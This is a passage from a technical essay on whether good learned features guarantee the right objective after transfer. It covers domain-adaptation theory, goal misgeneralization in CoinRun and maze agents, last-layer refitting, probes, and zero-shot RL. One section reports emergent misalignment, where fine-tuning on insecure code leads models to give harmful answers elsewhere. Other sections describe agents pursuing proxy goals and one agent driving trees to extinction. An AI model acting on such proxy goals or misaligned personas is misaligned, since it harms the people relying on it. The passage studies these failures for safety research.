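- Similar inputs: no two classifiers from the learner's class disagree much more often on inputs from one side than on inputs from the other.
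- A good joint classifier: a single classifier in the class has a low error rate on both source and target.

They prove that neither covariate shift plus similar inputs nor covariate shift plus a good joint classifier is enough for any algorithm that has no labelled target examples. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the precise form. For either pair of assumptions, there are source and target inputs such that, for every algorithm and all sample sizes, some labelling satisfies both assumptions and still gives the algorithm an error rate of at least ½ with probability at least ½. As with a and −a, the labelling is chosen after the algorithm is fixed, so it can be chosen to make that algorithm fail.

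Ben-David and colleagues illustrate the first failure with alternating points on a line, which could be the widths of parts. All training parts have even widths, from 2 to 12 millimetres, and belong in the left bin. All new parts have odd widths, from 1 to 11 millimetres, and belong in the right bin. The same rule relates width to the correct bin in both sets, so covariate shift holds. The two sets of widths are also interleaved, and a finer spacing would make them arbitrarily similar. The arm sends parts narrower than a single cut-off to the right. Any cut-off that sorts all the training parts correctly gets at least five of the six new widths wrong.

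In an example of the second failure, all training parts weigh 200 or 800 grams, the light ones go left and the heavy ones right, and all new parts weigh 500 grams. Cut-offs at 400 and 600 grams both fit the training data perfectly, and one of them also sorts the new parts correctly. A sample of the new parts shows their weight but not which side they belong on. Some overlap between old and new inputs would not be enough to fix this, because labelled 500-gram parts could be so rare in the source that none appears in the training data.

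Similar inputs and a good joint classifier do suffice together. Apart from a term for sampling error, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + ½·d + λ

where d is the distance between the two input distributions, and λ is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any one classifier achieves. Covariate shift becomes redundant, as Redko and colleagues note. A small λ means that one head serves both situations, which is the order of quantifiers that a carried-over head needs. A learner can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but it cannot evaluate λ without target labels.

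These theorems cover sorting inputs into two classes, so they apply to agents only by analogy. The CoinRun agent resembles the arm with the 500-gram parts, because a policy that went for the coin would have done well on both old and new levels. An arm with a new sorting rule has the opposite problem, because d is 0 but λ may be large.

Learned features do not remove the need for labels. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) gives the example of two image collections, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits), which have no images in common, so covariate shift is meaningless for them. Practical methods map both collections into a shared feature space, where they may overlap, and minimize the source error and the distance between the two sets of features. They leave out λ because they cannot compute it. But the features could place new parts that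 belong in the right-hand bin exactly where training parts that belong in the left-hand bin lie, and vice versa. The source error and the distance would then both be 0, but the classifier would put every new part in the wrong bin.

Using unlabelled inputs from the new task can even make predictions worse. A common method called reweighting gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose the training parts' widths are spread evenly from 0 to 100 millimetres, and parts between 70 and 90 belong on the left while the rest belong on the right. All the new parts are wider than 90. Ordinary training puts the single cut-off at 70, which sends every new part left. Reweighting relies on the training parts above 90 and sends every new part right. This cuts the error from 100% to 0 if the old rule still holds, but raises it from 0 to 100% if the new parts belong on the left.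 The training data are identical in both cases. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that reweighting cannot be trusted when the new task provides only unlabelled data.

A learner sometimes needs to know which inputs it will receive, even if it knows every label. Suppose an arm must place light and heavy parts on the right and medium ones on the left. With a single weight cut-off, it can sort light and medium parts, or medium and heavy ones, but not all three, so an arm that will receive only two of the weights must know which two. Redko and colleagues report a theorem built on this configuration, in which every learner that ignores the target inputs fails. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which most of the data can be unlabelled target inputs, but they also find that even under very strong assumptions, the total data required grows without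 limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

### What if new tasks come from the training distribution?

Under the first premise, either new task could occur. One might object that in practice the new task usually comes from the same source as the training tasks, in which case training does provide information about it.

Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case. Their algorithm samples training tasks at random and estimates each task's rewards and transitions from experience, using optimistic estimates where it has little data. It then looks for the policy with the highest average value across the sampled tasks. With probability at least 2/3, the resulting policy's average return is within ε of the best single policy's, and repeating the procedure can raise that probability. The agent needs no contact with the new task. The number of training tasks must be on the order of log N/ε²,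 where N measures the size of the policy class. For smoothly parametrized policies, log N is roughly the number of parameters, so a policy with 10,000 parameters and an ε of 0.1 would need roughly a million training tasks, ignoring constants.

The guarantee compares the agent with the best single policy. If the agent can tell from its observations which task it faces, one policy can do the right thing in every task. Otherwise, the best single policy does what works best on average. When 99% of tasks reward choosing the right-hand bin and 1% reward the left, that policy always chooses the right. It satisfies the guarantee with an ε of 0 but gets no reward on the rare task. The linear setting is similar. If the head is a in 90% of tasks and −a in 10%, the best single head is 0.8·a, with an excess risk of 0.04 on the common task and 3.24 on the rare one. The zero head would have an excess risk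 of 1 on both, so using the task frequencies makes the result on the rare task worse.

A low average regret limits how common such cases can be. If regret averages 0.01, at most 2% of tasks can have a regret above 0.5. That may be acceptable for sorting parts, although a firm with 10,000 new tasks could still see up to 200 with regret that high. A rare type of task, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, also has about an 82% chance of not appearing among 200 training tasks. The theorem assumes that total reward lies between 0 and 1 in every task, which rules out rare tasks with far higher stakes than the others. Minimizing the largest regret instead of the average would address rare failures more directly, but it needs its own assumptions.

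If large regret on a task is intolerable, Ye and colleagues recommend finding an environment close to the target and improving the policy there, rather than training on a diverse set of environments and hoping that the policy generalizes. A firm that sells general-purpose robot arms cannot follow this advice because it does not know the target in advance. Ye and colleagues leave open the case where new tasks come from a different distribution, of which the moved coin is an example.

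### What if the learning algorithm has a bias?

A second objection is that in the impossibility results, an adversary chooses the task after seeing the algorithm, whereas real training algorithms have an inductive bias, meaning they systematically favour some of the functions that fit their data over others. The objection is serious because an inductive bias can determine which function the algorithm learns when the data do not.

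Here is a small example. An agent predicts the value of a location from two features, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. In training they always occur together, the coin feature with a size of 1 and the end feature with a size of 2, and the correct value is 1. Any weights with

w_coin + 2·w_end = 1

fit the data perfectly. They include (1, 0), which values only the coin, and (0, ½), which values only the end. Among all the perfect fits, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights is (0.2, 0.4). Gradient descent that starts from zero weights arrives at this minimum-norm fit, because every training example changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 2.

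The coin then contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 of the prediction and the end contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. When somebody moves the coin, the agent predicts a value of 0.2 at the coin and 0.8 at the end, so it runs to the end. The data did not favour that goal. The bias of the algorithm selected it, through the relative size of the features:

| Size of the end feature (coin feature = 1) | Value predicted at the coin alone | Value predicted at the end alone |
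|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A refitted head could undo the difference in scale, so d_avg and d_worst are the same in every row, even though the agent's goal differs between rows. A transfer bound built on those quantities therefore cannot be used to tell whether an agent goes for the coin or for the end.

In principle, one labelled example of a coin away from the end would be enough to determine the weights. If its value is 1, the only exact fit is (1, 0), but gradient descent may take a long time to reach it. When 1% of the training examples show the coin without the end feature, gradient descent removes the error in one direction of weight space about 620 times more slowly than in the other. It soon learns what coin and end predict together, but learns only much later which of them determines the value. If training stops in between,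 the agent still values mainly the end, even though its data included examples of the coin without it.

The objection is right that behaviour on a new task is not arbitrary. Someone who knew the algorithm and the features well enough could predict it. But a guarantee would need the bias to favour the intended goal, and a preference for large features is unrelated to what designers intend. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, reach a similar conclusion about classifiers. They find a few conditions that permit guarantees, such as equal label probabilities in source and target, combined with a limit on how far the inputs differ. In practice one has to assume that such a condition holds, so every adaptive classifier fails on some problem. The example above is also much simpler than a deep network, where training changes the features along with the head.

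### What if the features cannot express the wrong objective?

An agent can only act on distinctions that its representation preserves. A robot arm whose features leave out colour cannot sort by colour, whatever head is trained on them. A theorem about features therefore has some bearing on objectives, because the representation limits which rules any head can implement.

Better features make this set larger. Suppose an arm sorts ten parts into two bins by the sign of a weighted sum of features. By a standard count, which assumes that the parts' feature values have no special alignment, one feature allows 2 ways of sorting the parts, two allow 20, three allow 92, and ten allow all 1,024, of which the designers want one. Every feature that makes a new rule learnable also makes other rules available, including some that nobody wants.

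If the few-shot guarantee covers every new head of length 1, it covers both a and −a, so a representation that satisfies it must support an accurate head for each. For example, a robot arm that could quickly learn any sorting rule can also carry out the exact reverse of that rule.

A designer could use the restriction to rule out a wrong objective by removing the features it would need. The CoinRun agent could not have run for the right-hand end if its features had contained no information about where the end was. But the designer must identify the proxy goal in advance, and the agent may need the same features to be competent, just as it must perceive walls to jump over them.

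The designer could also restrict the heads. If the arm can use only non-negative weights, and the heads for all new tasks also have only non-negative weights, no two unit heads are more than 90 degrees apart. With two features, the head (½, ½) then has an excess risk of at most 0.5 on any new task, compared with 1 for the best choice without the restriction. But the designer must know for every future task whether more of each feature is better or worse. The arm also cannot learn a rule such as "small parts to the right", however many labelled examples it receives.

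## Experiments in which useful features coexist with the wrong behaviour

The arguments so far show that a network could combine good features with a wrong rule, but not that trained networks do. Researchers can test this by refitting a trained network's head on labelled data from the new situation and measuring how much the behaviour improves. A large improvement means the features already contained enough information for the right rule, but the original head used it poorly. Most such tests use image classifiers. For agents and language models, the evidence comes mainly from changing the training data or from reading and editing internal activations.

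### Refitting the last layer of a classifier

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers that rely on a spurious cue, which correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. All but 240 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land, so a network can do well in training by relying mostly on the background.

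The researchers trained each network in the usual way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small balanced set of held-out examples, in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. The Waterbirds set had about 500 images, and the MultiNLI set had 3,678 sentence pairs, 613 from each of six groups. The researchers measured success by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the classifier gets wrong most often.

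| Dataset and task | Spurious cue | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Mean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a group, such as a religion | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

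Mean accuracy falls a little because it weights the groups by their share of the training data, where the cue usually helps.

These results fit the few-shot bounds well. A few hundred labels were enough to choose a head on top of existing features, but far too few to learn the features as well. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. The labelled examples also had to be ones the network had not trained on. Refitting on a balanced subset of the original training examples gave 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments, well below the figures in the table. The researchers attribute this to a network's features being distributed differently for training examples than for new ones.

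In Waterbirds, unlike in the multi-task model, the rule stays the same while the mix of inputs changes. A single head could have worked for both mixes, but ordinary training did not find it. The repair also required labels that an agent without feedback doesn't have. Kirichenko and colleagues mention that Rosenfeld and colleagues, who study classifiers for entirely unseen domains, call refitting on the target domain "cheating".

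### Was the feature in use before the refit?

A successful refit does not prove that the old head used the feature, or even that training on the task produced it. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to the balanced Waterbirds set. The network reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%, although no part of it had trained on the Waterbirds training set. The same procedure gave 73.1% on CelebA, so training on the task itself had added more there.

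The Dominoes images show the difficulty more clearly. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The bottom half determines the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied entirely on the top half and got every image in the worst group wrong. Refitting the head on balanced data raised the coat-and-dress score to a high level. But a network trained only on the digits, which had never seen a coat, did about as well after the same kind of refit, at 92.1%. With cars and trucks in the bottom half, the digit-trained network reached only 61.4%, and the network trained on the full images again did about the same. Refitting could not help much in that case because the features held little information about whether the picture showed a car or a truck.

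There is separate evidence that the old head did use the bird in Waterbirds. One network was trained only on images in which each bird appeared on its usual background, and its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. With the same head, it scored 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They also found that the network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 1 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background subtracts 2. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird", but it would answer correctly on a grey background. The wrong behaviour came from the relative weights of two features that the network used, much as in the earlier example of the agent with a coin feature and an end feature.

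### Where refitting falls short

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the Waterbirds result and then tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the 14,445 benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin. None of the 1,914 malignant cases do, so the researchers created some by adding patches to existing images. Their balanced set had 240 images, 60 for each combination of diagnosis and presence or absence of a patch.

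| Group | Accuracy with the old head | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

After refitting, accuracy on the old head's worst group rose by 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points, making them the new worst group. For both diagnoses, the refitted classifier was also more accurate on images with patches than on images without them, which is odd for a classifier that is supposed to ignore patches.

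Le and colleagues looked for the reason in individual neurons of the last feature layer. Some responded only to the lesion, and others only to patches or other irrelevant areas. Refitting could keep the lesion neurons and switch off the irrelevant ones. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one. A linear head can only scale such a neuron up or down, so it cannot keep the response to the lesion without also keeping the response to the patch. The researchers warn that the activation maps behind this analysis may be inaccurate.

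Under the two-part split of excess risk, the remaining error could come from the features or from choosing a head with so few labels. Le and colleagues did not separate these two sources, though they suggest that either the features or their refitting method may be at fault. A larger balanced set would help to tell which.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a limit to refitting the last layer. ImageNet classifiers tend to go by texture when an object's texture and shape indicate different classes. A standard network went by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Refitting its last layer on images without the original textures raised this to 34.0%, but a whole network trained on those images reached 81.4%. A representation can therefore contain a feature in a form too weak for a refitted last layer to rely on.

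### Agents that stay competent and miss the goal

Langosco and colleagues did not refit heads. They changed the environment after training and observed what the carried-over policy did. Besides CoinRun, they used two kinds of maze and a game with keys and chests:

- In the first maze, the agent looked for a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner.
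- In the second maze, it trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem, in 89% of 102 cases.
- In the third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

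In the second maze, nothing in training favoured shape over colour, so "reach the yellow thing" is wrong only if the designers meant the agent to reach lines. In the keys game, by contrast, collecting keys differed from earning reward even during training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this proxy partly because it encountered keys more often than rewards.

CoinRun's levels vary in layout, obstacles and enemies, and the agent learned from them to play well but not to go for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and larger percentages reduced the misses further. In the first maze, they placed the cheese at random within a region at the corner. The agent did better as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Some counterexamples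 in training were not always enough, which fits the earlier calculation of how slowly gradient descent learns from rare ones. Both experiments trained the entire network on the new mix of levels, so they cannot show whether the features or their use changed.

The share of coins that an agent collects is a poor guide to its objective. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. The trained agent sometimes kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

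Armstrong and colleagues then let the agent explore 50 of the new levels without reward, and their algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. A person looked at a typical image for each and picked the coin. After further training on the new levels with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without the human choice, got it 65.42% of the time. A single bit of human input could replace labels because the algorithm had already narrowed the options to two. The method is proprietary and some of the researchers work for the company that owns it, so outsiders cannot easily check how it found the right two candidates.

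### Two outputs with different proxies

The CoinRun agent has two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

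They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall. If the actor had sought the position the critic rated highest, the agent would have stayed there, but in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although both had trained on the same experience with a reward for the coin.

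The inequality in the earlier section links prediction error to regret on the assumption that the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value. An actor trained alongside a critic might not do so, and Langosco and colleagues point out that it could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the true values. A guarantee for the critic's head would then do little to constrain the agent's behaviour.

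### Longer episodes and different goals

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Monster Gridworld, where monsters chase an agent that collects apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain, then on apples.

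The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does nearly as well there as one that prefers them only when it needs them. The agent trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and it gathered fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. Its behaviour was somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when needed. The agent trained on 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

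The two goals here were distinguishable in training, unlike the two reward functions in CoinRun, because the short-episode agent received reward for apples and never for a shield. Shah and colleagues stress that information about the right goal can be present but affect the training score too little to determine what the agent learns. All three agents could clearly collect apples, but nobody refitted the short-episode agent to see how quickly it would switch.

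Another of their environments, Tree Gridworld, shows what can happen before such a correction takes effect. An agent that never stops learning earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. As it became better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction, and later feedback could not bring them back. Few-shot guarantees cover the number of labels a learner needs, but not the harm done by the actions that produce those labels.

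None of these experiments established what the agent's features contained. The agents were competent, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that policies that failed at the intended goal could still collect proxy reward. But a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin might have a good coin feature and give it little weight, or it might have hardly any coin feature.

### A goal feature inside a maze-solving agent

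In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues. During its training, the cheese had always been in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose at some point between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distances, including that from the decision point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent therefore had no single fixed preference and was more likely to go for the cheese when it was nearby.

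The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations) about halfway through the network marked where the cheese was. To test whether the policy used these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze and checked whether the most likely action at the decision point changed. The action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

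Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot. The agent often went to that spot. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but it was still hard to steer the agent to targets far from the route to the top right-hand corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

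This is better evidence than a successful refit, because it shows that the carried-over policy was already using the right feature. The policy still ran to the corner in some mazes, so having and using the right feature is not enough to ensure the intended behaviour. The researchers did not identify the circuit behind the corner-seeking. The results also do not show whether the network has an internal goal in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, since either a search or a reflex could use a marker for cheese.

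### Right answers inside language models

Researchers look for hidden knowledge in language models by training probes, which are small classifiers, on the models' internal activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from a list of premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one altered detail. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a probe trained on other logical structures scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one in about 96% of pairs.

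Most of this information had reached the model's output. The difference between the model's YES and NO scores ranked valid above invalid conclusions in about 89% of pairs. But the difference was above zero for all 1,200, so the model always answered YES. When the researchers required a difference of about 2.9 instead of 0, in effect refitting a single number in the head, accuracy rose to 81.0%. They chose this cut-off using 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, in rotation.

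They also found a repair that needs no labelled examples. When half of the conclusions are known to be valid, setting the cut-off at the median score also gave 81.0%. This is an exception to the rule that correcting a wrong head requires labels, but it works only if the share of valid conclusions is known and the scores are in roughly the right order.

In some tests the ranking was wrong. When Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 4 billion parameters to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" otherwise, it ranked the valid conclusion higher in only 3% of pairs under one ordering of the options. No cut-off can fix this ranking, but reversing it would make it nearly perfect. The sorting arm had the same problem with the heads a and −a.

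The 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary YES and NO answers no longer said YES every time, and it got 93.2% right. This fault may therefore be rare in the much larger models that firms deploy, though Villuri and colleagues tested nothing above 8 billion parameters. Checking a conclusion also means answering a question that has a right answer, which differs from an agent pursuing a goal over many steps.

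Probes raise the same doubt as refitted heads, since a probe is itself a newly fitted head. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct result of a calculation even when the model printed a wrong one. But the model's activations also contain the numbers in the question, so a probe could learn to do the arithmetic itself. The paper concludes that the evidence does not fully support the claim that the probe reads a clean copy of the right answer. Villuri and colleagues found that a probe still ranked 82% of pairs correctly with the premises removed, so part of the signal was how plausible a conclusion sounded. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible properties of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

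*Structured but Silent* (2026) reviews earlier reports of the same gap, including factual knowledge that is present in intermediate activations but often missing from the generated text. An agent's behaviour can also agree with its internal information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the agent that the useless key influenced had a rough internal map of approximately where it and the goal were, and its actions were broadly consistent with what the probes decoded. An observer can learn from such a map what information the agent has about the goal's location, but not how the agent will weigh the goal against a key.

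### Narrow fine-tuning and conduct on other tasks

In the multi-task model, each task has its own head, so refitting one head leaves the others unchanged. A language model uses the same weights for every request, so tuning it for one task can alter its behaviour on all the others. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

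*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes the 2025 experiments that first showed emergent misalignment. A model tuned to write vulnerable code gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model learned to write the same code in both cases, but the framing changed how it behaved elsewhere.

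The 2026 paper then tests whether the features behind this behaviour existed before fine-tuning. It identifies a small set of directions, shared by four unrelated domains, in the original model's activations and calls it a persona subspace. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. Together, these two interventions suggest that narrow training mostly changed how the model used features it already had. Applying the same removal to the weight updates instead of the activations had almost no effect, with a misalignment rate of 26.6%.

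*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. It also reports that different learning schedules produced no strong example of a model that fitted the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers have found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and have changed the models' behaviour by intervening on those directions.

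Fine-tuning can fail to use good shared features. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, models that each trained on a single geometric task about 5,075 cities developed clearly different internal maps depending on the task, but models that trained on several tasks at once developed similar maps, even when they had no task in common. When the researchers fine-tuned models already trained on all seven tasks to add new cities, some tasks put the new cities in a disconnected part of the map. Fine-tuning changes more than a task head, so these experiments separate features from their use less cleanly than last-layer refitting does.

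Researchers still do not agree on why the effects of narrow training spread so far. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning adds only a minimal adjustment to the weights, and that differences in training set-ups have made it hard to test the proposed explanations against one another. Its benchmark therefore pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and compares each model with itself before fine-tuning. Without that comparison, a high rate of bad answers could reflect behaviour the original model already had.

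## When the new task's reward function is given at test time

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent receives the new task's reward function but, like the CoinRun agent, does no further learning. The CoinRun agent was not told which of the rewards consistent with its training applied in the new levels. Giving the agent the reward function violates the third premise of the impossibility argument, that nothing the agent observes depends on which task it faces.

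Di Ventura and colleagues formalize a setting in which the states, actions and effects of actions stay the same across tasks, and only the reward changes. They exclude fine-tuning, because it uses extra data from the new task, and planning, because it creates behaviour that the trained network doesn't already encode. The limit on other computation is less clear, but on their strictest reading, the amount must not grow with the number of behaviours the network encodes.

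An agent given a reward function can evaluate it at every state in its stored experience and use the results as labels. Zero-shot methods therefore do something close to refitting a head, with one label per stored state.

### Successor features and stored policies

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) expresses the reward for a step as a weighted sum of features, φ·w. For example, φ might count the coins and gems the agent picks up in that step. The weights w = (1, −1) then reward coins and penalize gems.

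The successor features of an action a in state s are the discounted totals of φ that the agent can expect if it takes a and then follows policy π:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ_1 + γ·φ_2 + γ²·φ_3 + … ]

The value of the action under that policy is ψ(s, a)·w. Since ψ does not depend on w, the agent can learn it once for each policy and then evaluate that policy under any new weights with one dot product.

Generalized policy improvement combines several stored policies. In each state, the agent values every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value it finds. Suppose an agent has stored one policy that is optimal for collecting coins and another that is optimal for collecting gems:

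| First action, then stored policy | Coins, gems | Value if w = (1, −1) | Value if w = (−1, 1) | Value if w = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then coin policy | 6, 1 | 5 | −5 | −7 |
| Right, then coin policy | 4, 2 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| Left, then gem policy | 1, 3 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Right, then gem policy | 0, 7 | −7 | 7 | −7 |

The agent goes left when gems are bad and right when coins are bad, although it trained on neither task. Barreto and colleagues prove that if the stored policies' values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. When coins and gems are both bad, this guarantees a return of only −4. An agent that avoided both would get 0, but neither stored policy does that.

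A second theorem limits the regret on the new task:

regret ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) · ( φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε )

Here φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector, w_j are the weights of training task j, and ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates of its stored policies' values. The bound depends on the distance between the new weights and the nearest training weights.

Suppose φ_max is 1, all weight vectors have length 1, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0. Every return lies between −10 and 10, so regret cannot exceed 20. If the training weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the new weights are (1, −1)/√2, the nearest training weights are 0.765 away. The bound is 15.3, which rules out very little. With 1,000 training weight vectors spaced evenly around the unit circle, the nearest is at most 0.0031 away and the bound falls to about 0.06.

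The sorting arm with 1,000 heads had no way to select one for a new task. Here the new task's weights determine which head to use. The distance in the bound also distinguishes a set of two training tasks from a set of 1,000, whereas the diversity constant ν is 1/2 for both. But keeping the distance small requires many more training tasks as features are added. With ten features, it takes more than seven billion training tasks to come within 0.1 of every weight vector of length 1.

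Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to reach 12 target positions. They trained it on four of them, and its performance also improved on the other eight. Each task's weight vector had a single 1 and eleven zeros, so every test task was √2 away from every training task. At that distance the bound exceeds the largest possible regret, so it cannot explain the success. The choice of features probably mattered more, because they were the negative distances to all 12 targets and could already express the rewards of the eight test tasks.

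In another experiment, an agent moved through four rooms containing three classes of objects, whose values changed across 250 tasks. It earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method that reuses old policies. But in this experiment the agent had to estimate the weights from the rewards it received, so it was refitting from labels.

### Forward-backward representations

Successor features work only for rewards that the chosen features can express. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) let the agent learn its own features from the environment's dynamics.

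The successor measure of a policy, M(s, a, s′, a′), is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a′ in state s′ if it starts with action a in state s and then follows the policy. Multiplying each number by the reward for (s′, a′) and adding up the results gives the value of the starting action. M therefore determines the policy's value under every possible reward. However, a full table of M has one row and one column for every state-action pair, and each policy needs its own table.

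The method compresses these tables into two networks, F and B, which each output d numbers:

M_z(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′)·ρ(s′, a′)

F describes where the agent is heading, and B describes how a state can be reached. ρ is each state-action pair's share of the training data, and z is a vector of d numbers that specifies one policy, π_z, from a family. Training uses observed transitions and random values of z, but no rewards.

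When somebody supplies a reward function r, the agent computes

z = E[ r(s, a)·B(s, a) ]

as an average over its training data. Then, in each state, it takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

Touati and Ollivier prove that if the factorization is exact for every z, this policy is optimal for any bounded reward. Multiplying both sides of the factorization by the reward and summing over all pairs (s′, a′) turns the left side into the value of action a under π_z and the right side into F(s, a, z)·E[r·B], which equals F(s, a, z)·z. By definition, π_z takes the action that maximizes this quantity, so it is greedy with respect to its own action values and therefore optimal.

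The quantifiers are in the same order as in the few-shot theorems because the policy depends on the task. Here, however, the agent has an explicit formula for choosing the policy.

The formula also avoids the earlier problem with rotated features, in which an engineer installed the correct head on an arm whose features had swapped places. If training produces a rotated B, it also produces a matching F, and z rotates with them because the agent computes z from its own B, so the behaviour stays the same. An engineer could still cause that failure by copying z from one trained agent to another.

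In a finite environment, an exact factorization exists if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. For a grid with 104 cells and four actions, d = 416 is enough, but an environment with images would require an impractically large d. With an approximate factorization, the regret is at most 3ε·max|r|/(1 − γ) if the error in F·B, averaged over the training data, is at most ε for every starting state-action pair.

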